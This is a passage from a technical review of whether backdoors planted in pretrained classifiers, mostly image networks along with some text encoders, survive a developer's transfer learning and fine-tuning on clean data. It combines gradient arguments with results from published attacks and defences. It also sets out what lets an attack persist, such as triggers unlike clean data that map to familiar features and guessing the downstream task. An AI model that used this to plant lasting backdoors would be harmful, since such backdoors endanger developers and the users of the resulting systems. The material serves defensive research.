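Their other results suggest that the class the new head assigns to triggered entries is not always arbitrary. When the original backdoor made news stories look like sports, the new head classified 99.99% of triggered entries as "athlete", and when it made them look like world news, the new head classified 99.94% as "office holder". The trigger word was the same in both cases, so its ordinary meaning can't explain the difference. More likely, the encoder gave triggered texts roughly the features of sports writing in the first case, and the new head had learned from clean data that such features mean "athlete".

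A backdoor tied to a source label can therefore still leave a target in the features. The trigger carried over much more strongly with the text encoders than with the Swedish traffic signs. One difference is how much of the old network the developer kept. Zhang and colleagues removed only the final classification head, whereas the developer in the traffic-sign test retrained three layers. Much of the sorting of inputs by class happens in a network's later layers, so features from just before the final head are more likely to resemble those of the target. The triggers and the types of network also differed, and neither study isolates the effect of which layers the developer keeps.

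### Freezing is not enough

If the layers that link the trigger to the attacker's chosen output are the ones the developer discards, the attack will fail even if all the other layers are frozen. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) provide an example in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*. In split learning, several participants keep their data private and run only the first layers of a shared network, while a server runs the rest. The researchers tested whether a malicious server could plant a backdoor without touching the participants' data or their part of the network. The attacks mostly failed, but the best one succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

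They then joined the two parts of that network, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on clean data.

| New training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, the same digits | 99.45% | 57.41% |
| EMNIST, handwritten letters | 95.77% | 0.25% |
| FMNIST, pictures of clothing | 87.02% | 3.2% |

The sharp drop on letters and clothing is hard to interpret. The study's attacks targeted class number zero, which is the figure 0 among digits but an unrelated letter or garment in the other collections, so the new tasks lacked the real target class. The attack success rate also doesn't show how the remaining triggered images were classified. They may have kept their correct labels, or they may have been grouped in some other wrong class, as Zhang and colleagues' encyclopedia entries were.

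The MNIST row is more informative. Only the last layer was new, while the classes and the frozen features stayed the same, yet success fell from 100% to 57.41%. If the triggered images had had nearly the same features as ordinary zeros, a new layer that classified 99.45% of digits correctly would have labelled almost all of them "0". Their features must therefore have been some distance from those of real zeros. The old last layer was trained on triggered images, so its boundary could include them, but the new one was trained only on clean digits, and nothing in that training would have put the boundary in the same place.

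Tajalli and colleagues suspect that the participants' early layers only passed the trigger pattern along and that the server's layers recognised it. The frozen layers included most of the server's, so the fall in the attack's success points to the final layer in particular. This result comes from one network, which the researchers chose because the attack had worked best on it, and the attack was unusual because the attacker did not directly control the early layers. It is still a clear case in which a developer froze nearly every layer and removed much of the backdoor.

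Even a backdoor in the features can fail when the new task uses different images. *TrojanZoo* tested this by transferring models between CIFAR10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The latent backdoor's success rate fell from 97.4% on the ImageNet subset to 10.0% after transfer to CIFAR10, which is about chance for ten classes. The BadNets backdoor fell only from 90.0% to 77.0%. Most attacks failed when models were transferred from CIFAR10 to ImageNet.

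*TrojanZoo* attributes this to overfitting, since the attacks that are strongest on their original data are also the most closely fitted to it. In Yao and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, latent backdoors survived a change of task, but the attacker had pictures of the new target class. The difference suggests that knowing the target class matters a great deal, and that an attacker who guesses the downstream task wrongly may have little success.

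*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial theoretical reason to expect a new classifier to inherit the fault. It analyses what a two-layer network learns from a single step of training. The learned part of the network's features depends only on how far an input points in certain directions set by the training data. Two inputs that match in those directions get the same learned features, however else they differ. The network therefore separates new classes well only when they resemble the classes it trained on.

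Yoo and colleagues did not study backdoors, and real extractors are much deeper and train for much longer. But if something similar holds for real extractors, they can go on detecting a trigger pattern in otherwise unfamiliar images, because the pattern looks the same on a Swedish sign as on an American one. It is much harder for the attacker to arrange in advance which of the developer's classes those images will be assigned to.

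## Why training on clean data can leave the backdoor untouched

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, including those that hold a backdoor, but how much each weight changes depends on its gradient. Training measures the network's errors with a loss, a number that is small when the predictions match the labels. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight's gradient is zero on every training example, gradient descent does not change it. The developer's examples contain no triggers, so the weights that respond to a trigger may get little or no gradient from them.

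### A classifier with one layer

The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which has a single layer and works directly on the pixels. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses one to explain why a model's biases can outlast retraining. The paper uses "bias" to mean a direction in the input to which the model is highly sensitive, such as a backdoor trigger.

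The classifier multiplies an input x by its weights w to get a score, w · x, called a logit. It turns the logit into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a positive logit gives more. For a training example xᵢ whose label yᵢ is 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual loss is

(σ(w · xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

The part in brackets is a single number, the error in the predicted probability. The gradient is therefore the training input itself, scaled up or down. Each step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, and after any number of steps on n examples

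w_new = w_old + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ. Now take a direction u at right angles to every training input, so that u · xᵢ = 0 for all of them. Multiplying both sides by u gives

u · w_new = u · w_old

The classifier stays exactly as sensitive to u, however long training lasts. The same is true if the developer minimises squared error, because the gradient of that loss is also a multiple of the input (*Mathematics of Continual Learning*, 2025).

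Training always leaves some input directions unaffected when there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Ten thousand pictures of skin lesions span at most ten thousand directions, so training can't affect the remaining 140,000 or more.

A real trigger need not lie wholly in those directions. If it is a yellow square in the corner, clean photographs also vary in that corner, and part of the pattern will overlap with them. Write the trigger as δ = δ_in + δ_out, where δ_in lies in the directions that the clean data occupy and δ_out is at right angles to them. After training, the trigger changes the logit by

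w_new · δ_in + w_old · δ_out

Training can change the first term, but the second comes directly from the attacker's weights. Developers often randomly crop and flip images during training, which gives the classifier more distinct inputs and leaves less of the trigger in δ_out.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has only two inputs. The first, a, is positive when the lesion looks like a mole and negative when it looks like a melanoma. The second is 0 in every clean image, and the trigger adds 1 to it. A high output probability means "benign". The attacker's weights on the two inputs are (1, 4).

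A melanoma with a = −2 has a logit of −2, so the classifier gives it a probability of 0.12 of being benign. The trigger raises the logit to −2 + 4 = 2 and the probability to 0.88.

The developer now trains on clean images, including this melanoma with its correct label, 0. The gradient for this image is 0.12 × (−2, 0), or about (−0.24, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (1, 4) to (1.024, 4). The second entry of every clean input is zero, so the second entry of every gradient is also zero, and the second weight stays at 4 however long training runs.

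The attack can still fail because the first weight changes. If training raises it to 3, the melanoma's logit without the trigger drops to −6. The trigger still adds 4, but the logit only reaches −2, so the classifier gets the image right. The trigger changes the class only of melanomas whose logits without it are between −4 and 0. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor less effective without changing the weight it relies on, by making the classifier more confident about images without the trigger.

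Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on clean data restores the first weight as it decays, but nothing restores the second, so decay would eventually remove the backdoor. The fraction lost per step is the learning rate (the step size) times the decay setting. At a rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, each weight loses a millionth of its value per step, so 10,000 steps leave about 99% of it, reducing the 4 to 3.96. Halving it would take about 690,000 steps. Even with a learning rate ten times higher, 10,000 steps would leave about 90%.

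### When the extractor has its own layer

The next simplest case has a separate extractor and head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers that are trained together. The extractor is a grid of weights B, so f(x) = Bx, and the head is a list of weights v, so the output is v · Bx.

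The gradient for B is again built from the training inputs. If u is orthogonal to all of them, Bu never changes, so the extractor maps u to the same features as before, while the features of inputs that resemble the training data change. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion and use it to explain why fine-tuned networks can do badly on unfamiliar images.

They were not studying backdoors, but their result suggests that a trigger's effect on the features can survive fine-tuning even if the attack stops working. In this network, a triggered input has the features Bx + Bδ. If the trigger lies outside the clean data, fine-tuning leaves Bδ unchanged. For the attack to work, however, Bx + Bδ must be close to the features of the target class, By, and fine-tuning can change both Bx and By. The trigger then shifts the features by the same amount as before, but may no longer bring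 them close to those of the target class.

In experiments on deep networks, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the head across ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy was higher on familiar images (85% versus 83%) but lower on unfamiliar ones (59% versus 66%). Full fine-tuning also changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. When the researchers trained the head first and then the whole network, both sets of features changed 10 to 100 times less. A developer who uses this method for better accuracy would presumably also disturb a backdoor less.

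### Units that stay silent on clean data

The same rule holds for each layer of a deeper network. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows that the update to a fully connected layer always lies in the span of that layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the previous layer. The paper's method relies on this to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones.

However, counting examples is less useful for the convolutional layers in most image networks, because they apply the same small filter all over the picture. A filter that covers a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels has only 27 inputs, and one photograph contains thousands of patches, so the patches in clean data will almost certainly span all 27 dimensions. If clean training leaves a backdoor in such a network intact, the reason is probably something other than a shortage of examples.

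*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposes that the backdoor can survive because it relies on units that are silent on clean images. A unit, or neuron, in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's total is well below zero on every clean image, a small change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so the loss doesn't change. Small changes to its outgoing weights don't affect the loss either, because those weights are multiplied by zero. The weights on both sides of the unit therefore have a gradient of zero on clean images, even if the unit responds strongly to the trigger.

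*BadNets* had already found units that responded only to the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also found them in networks for recognizing faces and spoken digits. They then fine-tuned three backdoored networks on clean data for the same tasks, and also tested a second version of each network in which triggered and ordinary inputs activate the same units. If a backdoor survives because its units stay inactive on clean inputs, fine-tuning should remove it more effectively from the second version.

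| Network | Separate units: attack success before | After fine-tuning | Shared units: attack success before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% |

For faces and digits, attack success is the share of triggered inputs that the network misclassifies as the attacker's target class. The traffic-sign attack has no target class, so its success is the share of the network's ordinary accuracy that is lost when the trigger is present. After fine-tuning, the first traffic-sign network classified 85.7% of ordinary signs correctly but only about 7% of triggered ones, an attack success of 92.1%.

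The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely affected the backdoor when it had its own units, but more than halved its success when it shared units. The digit results go slightly the other way, with a larger drop for the version with separate units. The face results fit worst, because fine-tuning removed that backdoor completely, even though Liu and colleagues use the face network to illustrate units that respond to the trigger and are inactive on clean inputs.

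This could happen in several ways. The researchers measured average activity in one layer, and a unit with a low average may still respond to a few clean images. Training can also change earlier layers, which clean images do activate, and so change what reaches a silent unit when the trigger is present. The rest of the network can also start to produce more confident predictions, as in the example where the first weight rose to 3. Silent units explain why some weights don't change, and defenders can look for these units and prune them, but a backdoor depends on more than those weights.

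### How a clean step changes the backdoor

A more general rule covers weights that do change during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) studies fine-tuning using two losses. The clean loss is the average loss on ordinary inputs with their correct labels. The backdoor loss is the average loss on triggered inputs when the target class counts as the correct label. The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works, so a developer wants it to be high.

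Write g_c and g_b for the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and η for the step size. A step on clean data changes the weights by −η g_c. For a small step, the backdoor loss changes by about

−η (g_b · g_c)

where g_b · g_c, calculated in the same way as w · x, is called the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the two gradients are at right angles, or one of them is zero, and the step leaves the backdoor loss about where it was.

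The rule follows from calculus and applies to any two tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use it to check whether learning a new task would damage performance on an old one. The rule relies on the loss being close to linear over the step. The gradients also change during training, so a later step may weaken a backdoor that an earlier one strengthened.

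In the two-weight classifier, the backdoor gradient for the triggered melanoma, with "benign" as the target, is (0.24, −0.12) at the starting weights. The gradient for the developer's clean image of the same melanoma is (−0.24, 0). Their inner product is about −0.06, so the clean step weakens the backdoor slightly. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted probability that the triggered melanoma is benign falls from 0.881 to 0.876. It falls because the clean step changes the first weight, though not the second, and the triggered image has the same first input as the clean one.

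Suppose the developer's next image is a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, also with a = −2 but with the correct label 1. Starting from the same weights, its gradient is (1.76, 0) and the inner product is 0.42. This step lowers the first weight to 0.82 and strengthens the backdoor, raising the triggered melanoma's probability of label 1 from 0.88 to 0.91, even though the image is genuine and correctly labeled.

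According to earlier work, the gradients for the clean task and the backdoor are often nearly perpendicular in practice. Most training steps on clean data would then barely weaken the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, but they stress that the clean task and the backdoor overlap much more in some cases.

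The inner product is also zero, whatever the angle, if the backdoor gradient itself is zero. Wei and colleagues argue that this is roughly the situation in a freshly poisoned network, because the attacker's training has already brought the backdoor loss to a minimum. The first-order rule then predicts no change, and what matters is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. If Δ is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and H describes the curvature of the backdoor loss, then moving a fraction t of the way along Δ raises that loss by about

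(t²/2) Δ · HΔ

If the loss curves upwards in that direction, the increase is tiny at first and grows with the square of the distance.

To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors, using all the clean data available so that a lack of data couldn't explain a failure. The clean loss fell each time, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. They then moved the weights further along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, up to twice as far as fine-tuning had taken them. The backdoor loss rose substantially, while the clean loss barely rose. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a direction that would have removed these backdoors, but it stopped too early because the clean loss was already low.

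### A theorem that points the other way

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) studies models that their owners keep updating with new data, and proves that clean fine-tuning removes backdoors under certain assumptions. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount σ in every direction, like a bowl, and that the clean data come from the same distribution as the original clean training data.

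A bowl has one lowest point. For the clean loss, this is the set of weights that the model would have had without the attack. Poisoning shifts the model to a different point, but gradient descent on clean data, with suitable step sizes, leads back to the lowest point from anywhere. Li and colleagues also bound how far the poisoning can have moved the weights:

distance ≤ α‖∇L_p‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)

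Here α is the share of the training data that the attacker poisoned, and ‖∇L_p‖ is the size of the backdoor loss's gradient at the clean minimum. σ_p and σ_b are lower bounds on the curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. A larger poisoned share allows a larger distance, and in the theorem the backdoor then takes more steps to undo.

The theorem doesn't apply to the linear example, in which the second weight stayed at 4, because the clean loss there is flat along the second weight. On clean images, the two-weight classifier gives the same answers with weights (1, 4), (1, 0) or (1, −7). If one value of the second weight minimizes the loss, every value does, so where gradient descent stops depends on where it started, and the attacker chose the starting point. A linear classifier with fewer training examples than dimensions always has flat directions like this, so the theorem doesn't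 apply to it either.

Weight decay acts like an extra term in the loss that curves upwards slightly in every direction. Adding it to the example turns the valley into a very shallow bowl whose lowest point has a second weight of 0, so the theorem now applies and correctly predicts that the backdoor will disappear. But the curvature along the valley is only 0.0001. The theorem sets the learning rate at step t to 1/(σ_b t), so the first step would use a rate of 10,000, a million times the 0.01 in the example. At 0.01, the backdoor weight takes about 690,000 steps to halve, so removing the backdoor may take far more fine-tuning than any developer would do.

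The inner-product rule gives another view of the same difference. In Li and colleagues' setting, the attacker minimises a mixture of the two losses, so at the poisoned starting point

α g_b + (1 − α) g_c = 0

Unless the clean-task and backdoor gradients are both zero, they point in opposite directions, so their inner product is negative and a first step on the same clean data must weaken the backdoor. This happens when the model could not fit both the clean task and the backdoor perfectly. If a model has enough capacity to fit both perfectly, both gradients can be zero, and clean data from the original task then do not move it away from the backdoor. Data for a new task may still do so, since their gradient need not be zero.

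Deep networks are not strongly convex, and Li and colleagues' experiments match the theorem only in part. They repeatedly updated small image networks with clean pictures that changed a little each time, and counted how many updates a backdoor survived with a success rate above 50%. The theorem predicts that poisoning more of the original data always makes a backdoor take more work to remove. In the experiments, the backdoors did fade, but poisoning a larger share of the data prolonged their survival only up to a point. Beyond that point they survived fewer updates, and eventually not even one.

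Training for 20 passes over the data per update instead of 5 weakened the backdoor only a little more. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weights being stuck in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Higher learning rates helped much more. Backdoors also faded faster when the images changed more between updates. We would expect this from the linear argument, because more varied images occupy more directions, but the experiments don't show that this caused the faster fading.

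### What a new head can learn

In transfer learning, the developer also replaces the head. A linear head takes the extractor's features as input, so each of its gradients is a multiple of a feature list f(xᵢ), a fact Zhu and colleagues also use in their analysis. If the head's weights start at zero and the extractor is frozen, the trained head is a linear combination of the clean images' features. It therefore gives no weight to any direction orthogonal to all of those features.

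Suppose an extractor has two features. The first is positive for moles and negative for melanomas, and the second is always 0 on clean images. A new head's weights start at (0, 0), and training on clean images might bring them to (3, 0). If the trigger only switches on the second feature, changing a melanoma's features from (−2, 0) to (−2, 5), the logit stays at −6 and the trigger has no effect. If the trigger instead changes the features to (2, 0), which are those of an ordinary mole, the logit rises from −6 to 6 and the head classifies the melanoma as benign.

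By the same formula, a new weight at 0 stays at 0, just as the inherited weight stayed at 4. To survive full fine-tuning and still produce the target class, a trigger should therefore be unlike the clean images, so that training on them doesn't change the extractor's response to it. But it should produce features that the clean images also produce, so that the new head has learned to assign them to a class. This is an inference from the gradient formula that none of these studies tests directly, though it is consistent with the Swedish traffic sign results in *BadNets*, where the trigger detector survived without a target class. If the extractor is frozen, only the need for familiar features applies.

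In practice, developers usually start a new head from random weights, as Salman and colleagues did when they went on to test backdoors in real networks. If a feature is inactive on clean images, its weight stays at its random starting value, and a trigger that strongly activates the feature could push images into a class that nobody chose. Developers also often have more images than the extractor has features, so clean data may extend at least slightly in every direction of the feature space, and the head will then learn some weight for each direction.

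Familiar features also help the attacker when the whole network is fine-tuned. Gradients from clean data can change the later layers that turn mole-like features into the answer "benign". But the network uses the same layers to classify genuine moles, so training on correctly labelled moles keeps them working.

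## What retraining the whole network does to the backdoor

Gradients alone are not enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive full fine-tuning, because training on clean data can leave some of the backdoor's weights unchanged and still change the features it depends on. In experiments on image networks, some backdoors still worked more than 95% of the time after the developer retrained every layer, and others stopped working altogether.

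### Hundreds of passes over clean data

Long retraining hardly affected the attack of Ji and colleagues, which is triggered by one particular input. In their skin lesion system, the developer retrained every layer on about 2,600 labelled images. The researchers tested up to 500 passes through the data, and the attack success rate stayed at about 96% from 400 passes onwards. The rate levelled off after about 125 passes in the speech system and about 60 in the steering system.

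Accuracy on ordinary inputs levelled off too, which suggests that the network had fitted its training examples. Gradients are small at that point and further passes change little, so a backdoor that survives early training will probably survive the rest. Ji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not reduce the threat once it has reached its optimum. However, they tested only one training method at its default learning rate, and the learning rate matters a great deal.

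The backdoor's survival also depended on where in the extractor the attacker changed the weights. In the speech system, changing the extractor's last layer affected the features most directly, but the attack often failed after fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues say that the training "flushed" these changes because they were so close to the output.

A backdoor triggered by a single input may survive fine-tuning more easily than one triggered by a pattern. The single-input attack works if the finished system misclassifies one photograph and its close variants, so it can survive even if fine-tuning changes the features of most other images. A pattern has to bring the features of every image containing it close to those of the target class, and fine-tuning can disturb the features of any of these images.

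### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

To test a trigger pattern, Salman and colleagues trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on clean ImageNet and another on a version in which some dog photographs had a small yellow square. The labels were correct in both versions, so the second network could learn only that the square tends to go with dogs. The researchers then transferred both networks to several new tasks whose training images had no squares.

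The attack success rate here is the share of test images that the new classifier gets wrong when the square is added, out of those it gets right without it. Any wrong answer counts because the attack has no target class. A square can confuse even a clean network, for example by covering part of the picture, so the evidence for a backdoor is how much higher the rate is for the backdoored network than for the clean one.

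When the extractor was frozen, the network trained with the squares was easier to mislead on every new task than the one trained without them. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it on any task.

This result may not hold for other networks. Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR10 with several other standard designs. The effect carried over to all of them with frozen features, but under full fine-tuning they all seemed to resist the backdoor more than ResNet-18 did. The main evidence that the effect survives full fine-tuning therefore comes from the most susceptible network tested, and the researchers do not explain why it was more susceptible.

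They also varied how many of the ImageNet photographs carried the square. A small share was enough for the effect to carry over to the new classifiers. A larger share made the original network more sensitive to the square, but did not reliably strengthen the effect in the new classifiers.

The original network's sensitivity depends partly on its old head, which links the square to the dog classes. The developer throws that head away. The extractor may learn to detect the square from relatively few examples, with further examples mostly strengthening the link in the head. Salman and colleagues did not test this, but it would be consistent with *BadNets*, where a stronger response to the trigger inside the network did more damage after transfer.

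### Showing the trigger to the new classifier

A developer who knows about the square can add it to training images at random, equally often in every class. The square then does not help predict the correct class, and a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes in training. Salman and colleagues found that this removed the square's effect when the whole network was fine-tuned, but did not fully remove it when the extractor was frozen.

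Gradients can explain the difference. Images with the square activate the weights that respond to it, so those weights now get a gradient. Training can weaken the response itself if the extractor can change, but if it is frozen, the head can only learn to discount the response. It can't do this completely if the square alters features it needs to tell the classes apart. *Mudjacking* similarly reported that a new head trained on many correctly labelled triggered images recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

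So full fine-tuning can remove this backdoor if the training data include correctly labeled images with the yellow square. Ordinary clean data don't include such images, and a developer who doesn't know about the square can't add them.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A network can pick up similar faults without any attacker. Salman and colleagues looked for natural biases that survive transfer in the same way.

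In the first test, the researchers pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then adapted the network to 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, all without people. The new classifier was still biased towards "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether or not the extractor was frozen. A comparison network trained without pictures of people was also slightly sensitive to them, perhaps because of other objects in the photographs with people.

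The second test used 10,000 celebrity faces labelled "old" or "young". Men made up 80% of the old faces and women 80% of the young ones, so the network learned to use gender as a clue to age. The researchers then adapted it to three new sets of faces, one with only women, one with 20% men and one with equal numbers of men and women. In each set, half the faces of each gender were old, so gender no longer predicted age. In every case, even after full fine-tuning, the new classifier was more sensitive to gender than one built on an extractor trained on balanced data.

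Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the effect of the yellow square but not the effect of gender, possibly because the square has little to do with the rest of the picture. A network can stop responding to the square without doing worse at its task. Gender affects much of the face, and the features that encode it may overlap with those that encode age. Salman and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in their networks' training data and tasks.

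The third test needed no special training data. An ordinary ImageNet network associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence" and a round yellow shape with "tennis ball". CIFAR10 has neither class. When Salman and colleagues laid these patterns over CIFAR10's test images, classifiers built from the ImageNet network put a disproportionate number of the images in one class, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. Networks trained only on CIFAR10 spread their predictions almost evenly over the ten classes. The fence pattern also skewed the predictions of classifiers for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

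Here nobody tampered with the network, yet a pattern acts much like a trigger. Fine-tuning evidently leaves many of an extractor's old responses in place if the new data don't involve them, and a backdoor is one such response. With a backdoor, though, an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident and, in the stronger attacks, can also choose which wrong answer the network gives.

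### When retraining removes the backdoor

Full fine-tuning defeated the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, which had worked every time on faces while the affected layers stayed frozen. The backdoor was in the 14th of the face network's 16 layers, and retraining any earlier layer reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

The attack depends on the 14th layer giving triggered images nearly the same features as photographs of the target person. If retraining changes the earlier layers, the 14th layer's input changes too, and the match can break. During training, the developer's labels correct any drift in the features of clean photographs of the target. The training data contains no triggered images, so drift in their features goes uncorrected.

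Retraining enough layers removed the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary faces fell as more layers changed. The developer had only about 6,000 photographs of 65 people, which is not much for a network of this size. Developers were also unlikely to retrain that many layers. Yao and colleagues point to tutorials from Google and Facebook that recommended training only the last layer, and a developer who followed them would have left the backdoor in place.

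Ji and colleagues' attack survived full fine-tuning and this one didn't, although both put the fault in the features. Their attack targeted a single input, while this one targeted any image with the pattern. The networks and the training also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

The traffic-sign comparison in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* shows that the type of backdoor matters even when the task hardly changes. The attacker trained on 19,829 images from ten classes of German sign, and the developer trained on 3,158 images from ten matching Belgian classes. The attacks had no target class, so the researchers measured accuracy on triggered signs, which rises as a backdoor fades. Every starting network was at least twice as accurate without the trigger as with it.

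The two tasks are nearly identical, so an unfamiliar task can't explain why the BadNets backdoor slowly faded or why the backdoor written directly into the weights was gone after one pass.

The paper does not explain the difference between the two, but a result from Li and colleagues may help. In their continually updated models, backdoors learned during the original training usually lasted longer than those added in later fine-tuning. They suggest that full training spreads the hidden features more widely through the network. Direct edits to a finished network may be even more concentrated than changes from fine-tuning, and so easier to disrupt.

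The traffic-sign researchers also built a backdoor into a network's design instead of its weights. Fine-tuning did not affect it, and it even survived retraining from scratch, in which the developer replaces every weight with a random one before training again. Retraining from scratch completely removed both weight-based backdoors. Training changes only a network's weights, so it can't be relied on to remove a fault elsewhere.

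### How hard the training pushes

When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, the success rates of all three attacks they tried fell to 50% or below after a single update.

A constant learning rate that high also damaged the model. After 15 updates, accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on handwritten digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR10. The researchers then tried a schedule that starts at zero, climbs to a high rate and comes back down during each update. In most cases this removed the backdoor in a single update, and accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR10.

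This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning often moves the weights in a direction that would remove a backdoor but stops too soon. A high learning rate moves the weights further before training converges. However, developers usually fine-tune at low rates to keep what the extractor has learned, and low rates also protect a backdoor. The networks in these experiments kept the same ten classes throughout, so the schedule may not work as well when a developer adds a new head for a new task.

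### Attacks that expect full fine-tuning

By November 2026, Jin and colleagues had tested whether an attacker who expects full fine-tuning can prepare for it. They compared several older attacks with a new one, Poison-then-Hide, each time with the developer retraining the whole network on clean data. The attacker knew roughly what the task would be and had separate images of the same kind. The table gives the share of all triggered test images that the retrained network assigned to the target class.

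| Downstream task | Network | Latent Backdoor | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | not reported | 53.81% | 52.33% | 54.10% |
| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | ResNet-50 | 2.26% | 12.30% | 22.40% | 87.05% |
| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | CLIP | 1.88% | 2.10% | 2.01% | 60.41% |
| Lymph node tissue, 2 classes | ResNet-50 | 50.66% | 97.33% | 97.42% | 97.78% |
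| Lymph node tissue, 2 classes | CLIP | 49.39% | 53.10% | 59.88% | 73.30% |

These rates include images that already belonged to the target class, so an attack that fails completely still scores about 2.2% with 45 equally common classes and about 50% with two. The older attacks' scores of about 2% on aerial photographs, and Latent Backdoor's score of about 50% on tissue, therefore mean that the backdoor was completely gone.

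Jin and colleagues say that older attacks often fail under full fine-tuning on a different kind of task, with success rates falling to between 1% and 3%. That is right for aerial photographs with CLIP, but the other results in the table are more mixed. On tissue images with ResNet-50, two older attacks did as well as the new one. If half the test images showed tumours, a success rate of 97% means the system missed about 95% of tumours when the trigger was present. On house numbers, the three attacks had almost the same success rates. The new attack's advantage is large on aerial photographs and moderate on tissue images with CLIP.

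Full fine-tuning can break the assumptions behind the older attacks. According to Jin and colleagues, Latent Backdoor needs part of the extractor to stay frozen, and Hibernated Backdoor and FAB need the new task to resemble the old one. Poison-then-Hide needs the attacker to anticipate the new task and what the target class will look like.

Full fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. On aerial photographs with ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide had a success rate of 0.01% before the developer's training and 87.05% after it. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because before that training the network classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly. Still, the developer's clean training produced a system with a working backdoor. We know from the gradient argument that a clean training step can strengthen a backdoor, but Jin and colleagues say that their analysis does not explain how this one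 becomes active.

### How close the attacker's guess has to be

The attacker in these tests had images from the same collection the developer used. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack when the developer used a different collection of aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the target class in both collections. The new attack's flip rate was 87.46% for ResNet-50, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, an image extractor trained without labels. The best older targeted attack reached 17.93% on ResNet-50. The CLIP figure is uncertain by about 17 points either way because the five runs varied a lot.

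The attack failed when the pictures changed more. The attacker had prepared for street photographs of house numbers, with the digit two as the target. After fine-tuning, the flip rate on such photographs was 45.22%. It fell to 1.07% when the researchers tested the same fine-tuned systems on handwritten digits. When the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits from the start, the flip rate was only 0.04%, although the system classified 99.39% of ordinary digits correctly.

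The two collections have the same ten classes, so the attacker had guessed the target class exactly. That wasn't enough, because a handwritten two looks very different from a two on a house. The attack is therefore a smaller threat to developers whose images are unusual than to those who work with standard kinds of medical scan or satellite picture.

Plenty of clean data did not protect the developer when the attacker had guessed well. In another house-number test, the developer fine-tuned on about 600,000 images, and the attack success rate was still about 55%. The researchers varied the attacker's data from 3,000 to 73,000 images, and the rate stayed between 52% and 58%. They did not vary the amount of data the developer had, so the test can't show whether a developer with less would have been worse off.

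Jin and colleagues found that retraining did remove the backdoor when the developer's data included the original, correctly labelled versions of all 919 images that the attacker had tampered with. The flip rate was then zero, compared with 99.64% when the data included none of them. With a quarter or a half of them, the flip rate averaged a little under 50% but varied enormously between runs. A developer would have these images only by luck, for example if the attacker had used the same public collection.

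Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small number of added weights. With only 2.54% of the weights trained, the attack success rate on house numbers was 54.98%, almost the same as after full fine-tuning. This result comes from a single run with one network.

### Why CLIP resists more

The new attack was consistently weaker on CLIP than on ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's features shift more during clean fine-tuning. That is plausible, since a larger shift is more likely to separate triggered images from the target class.

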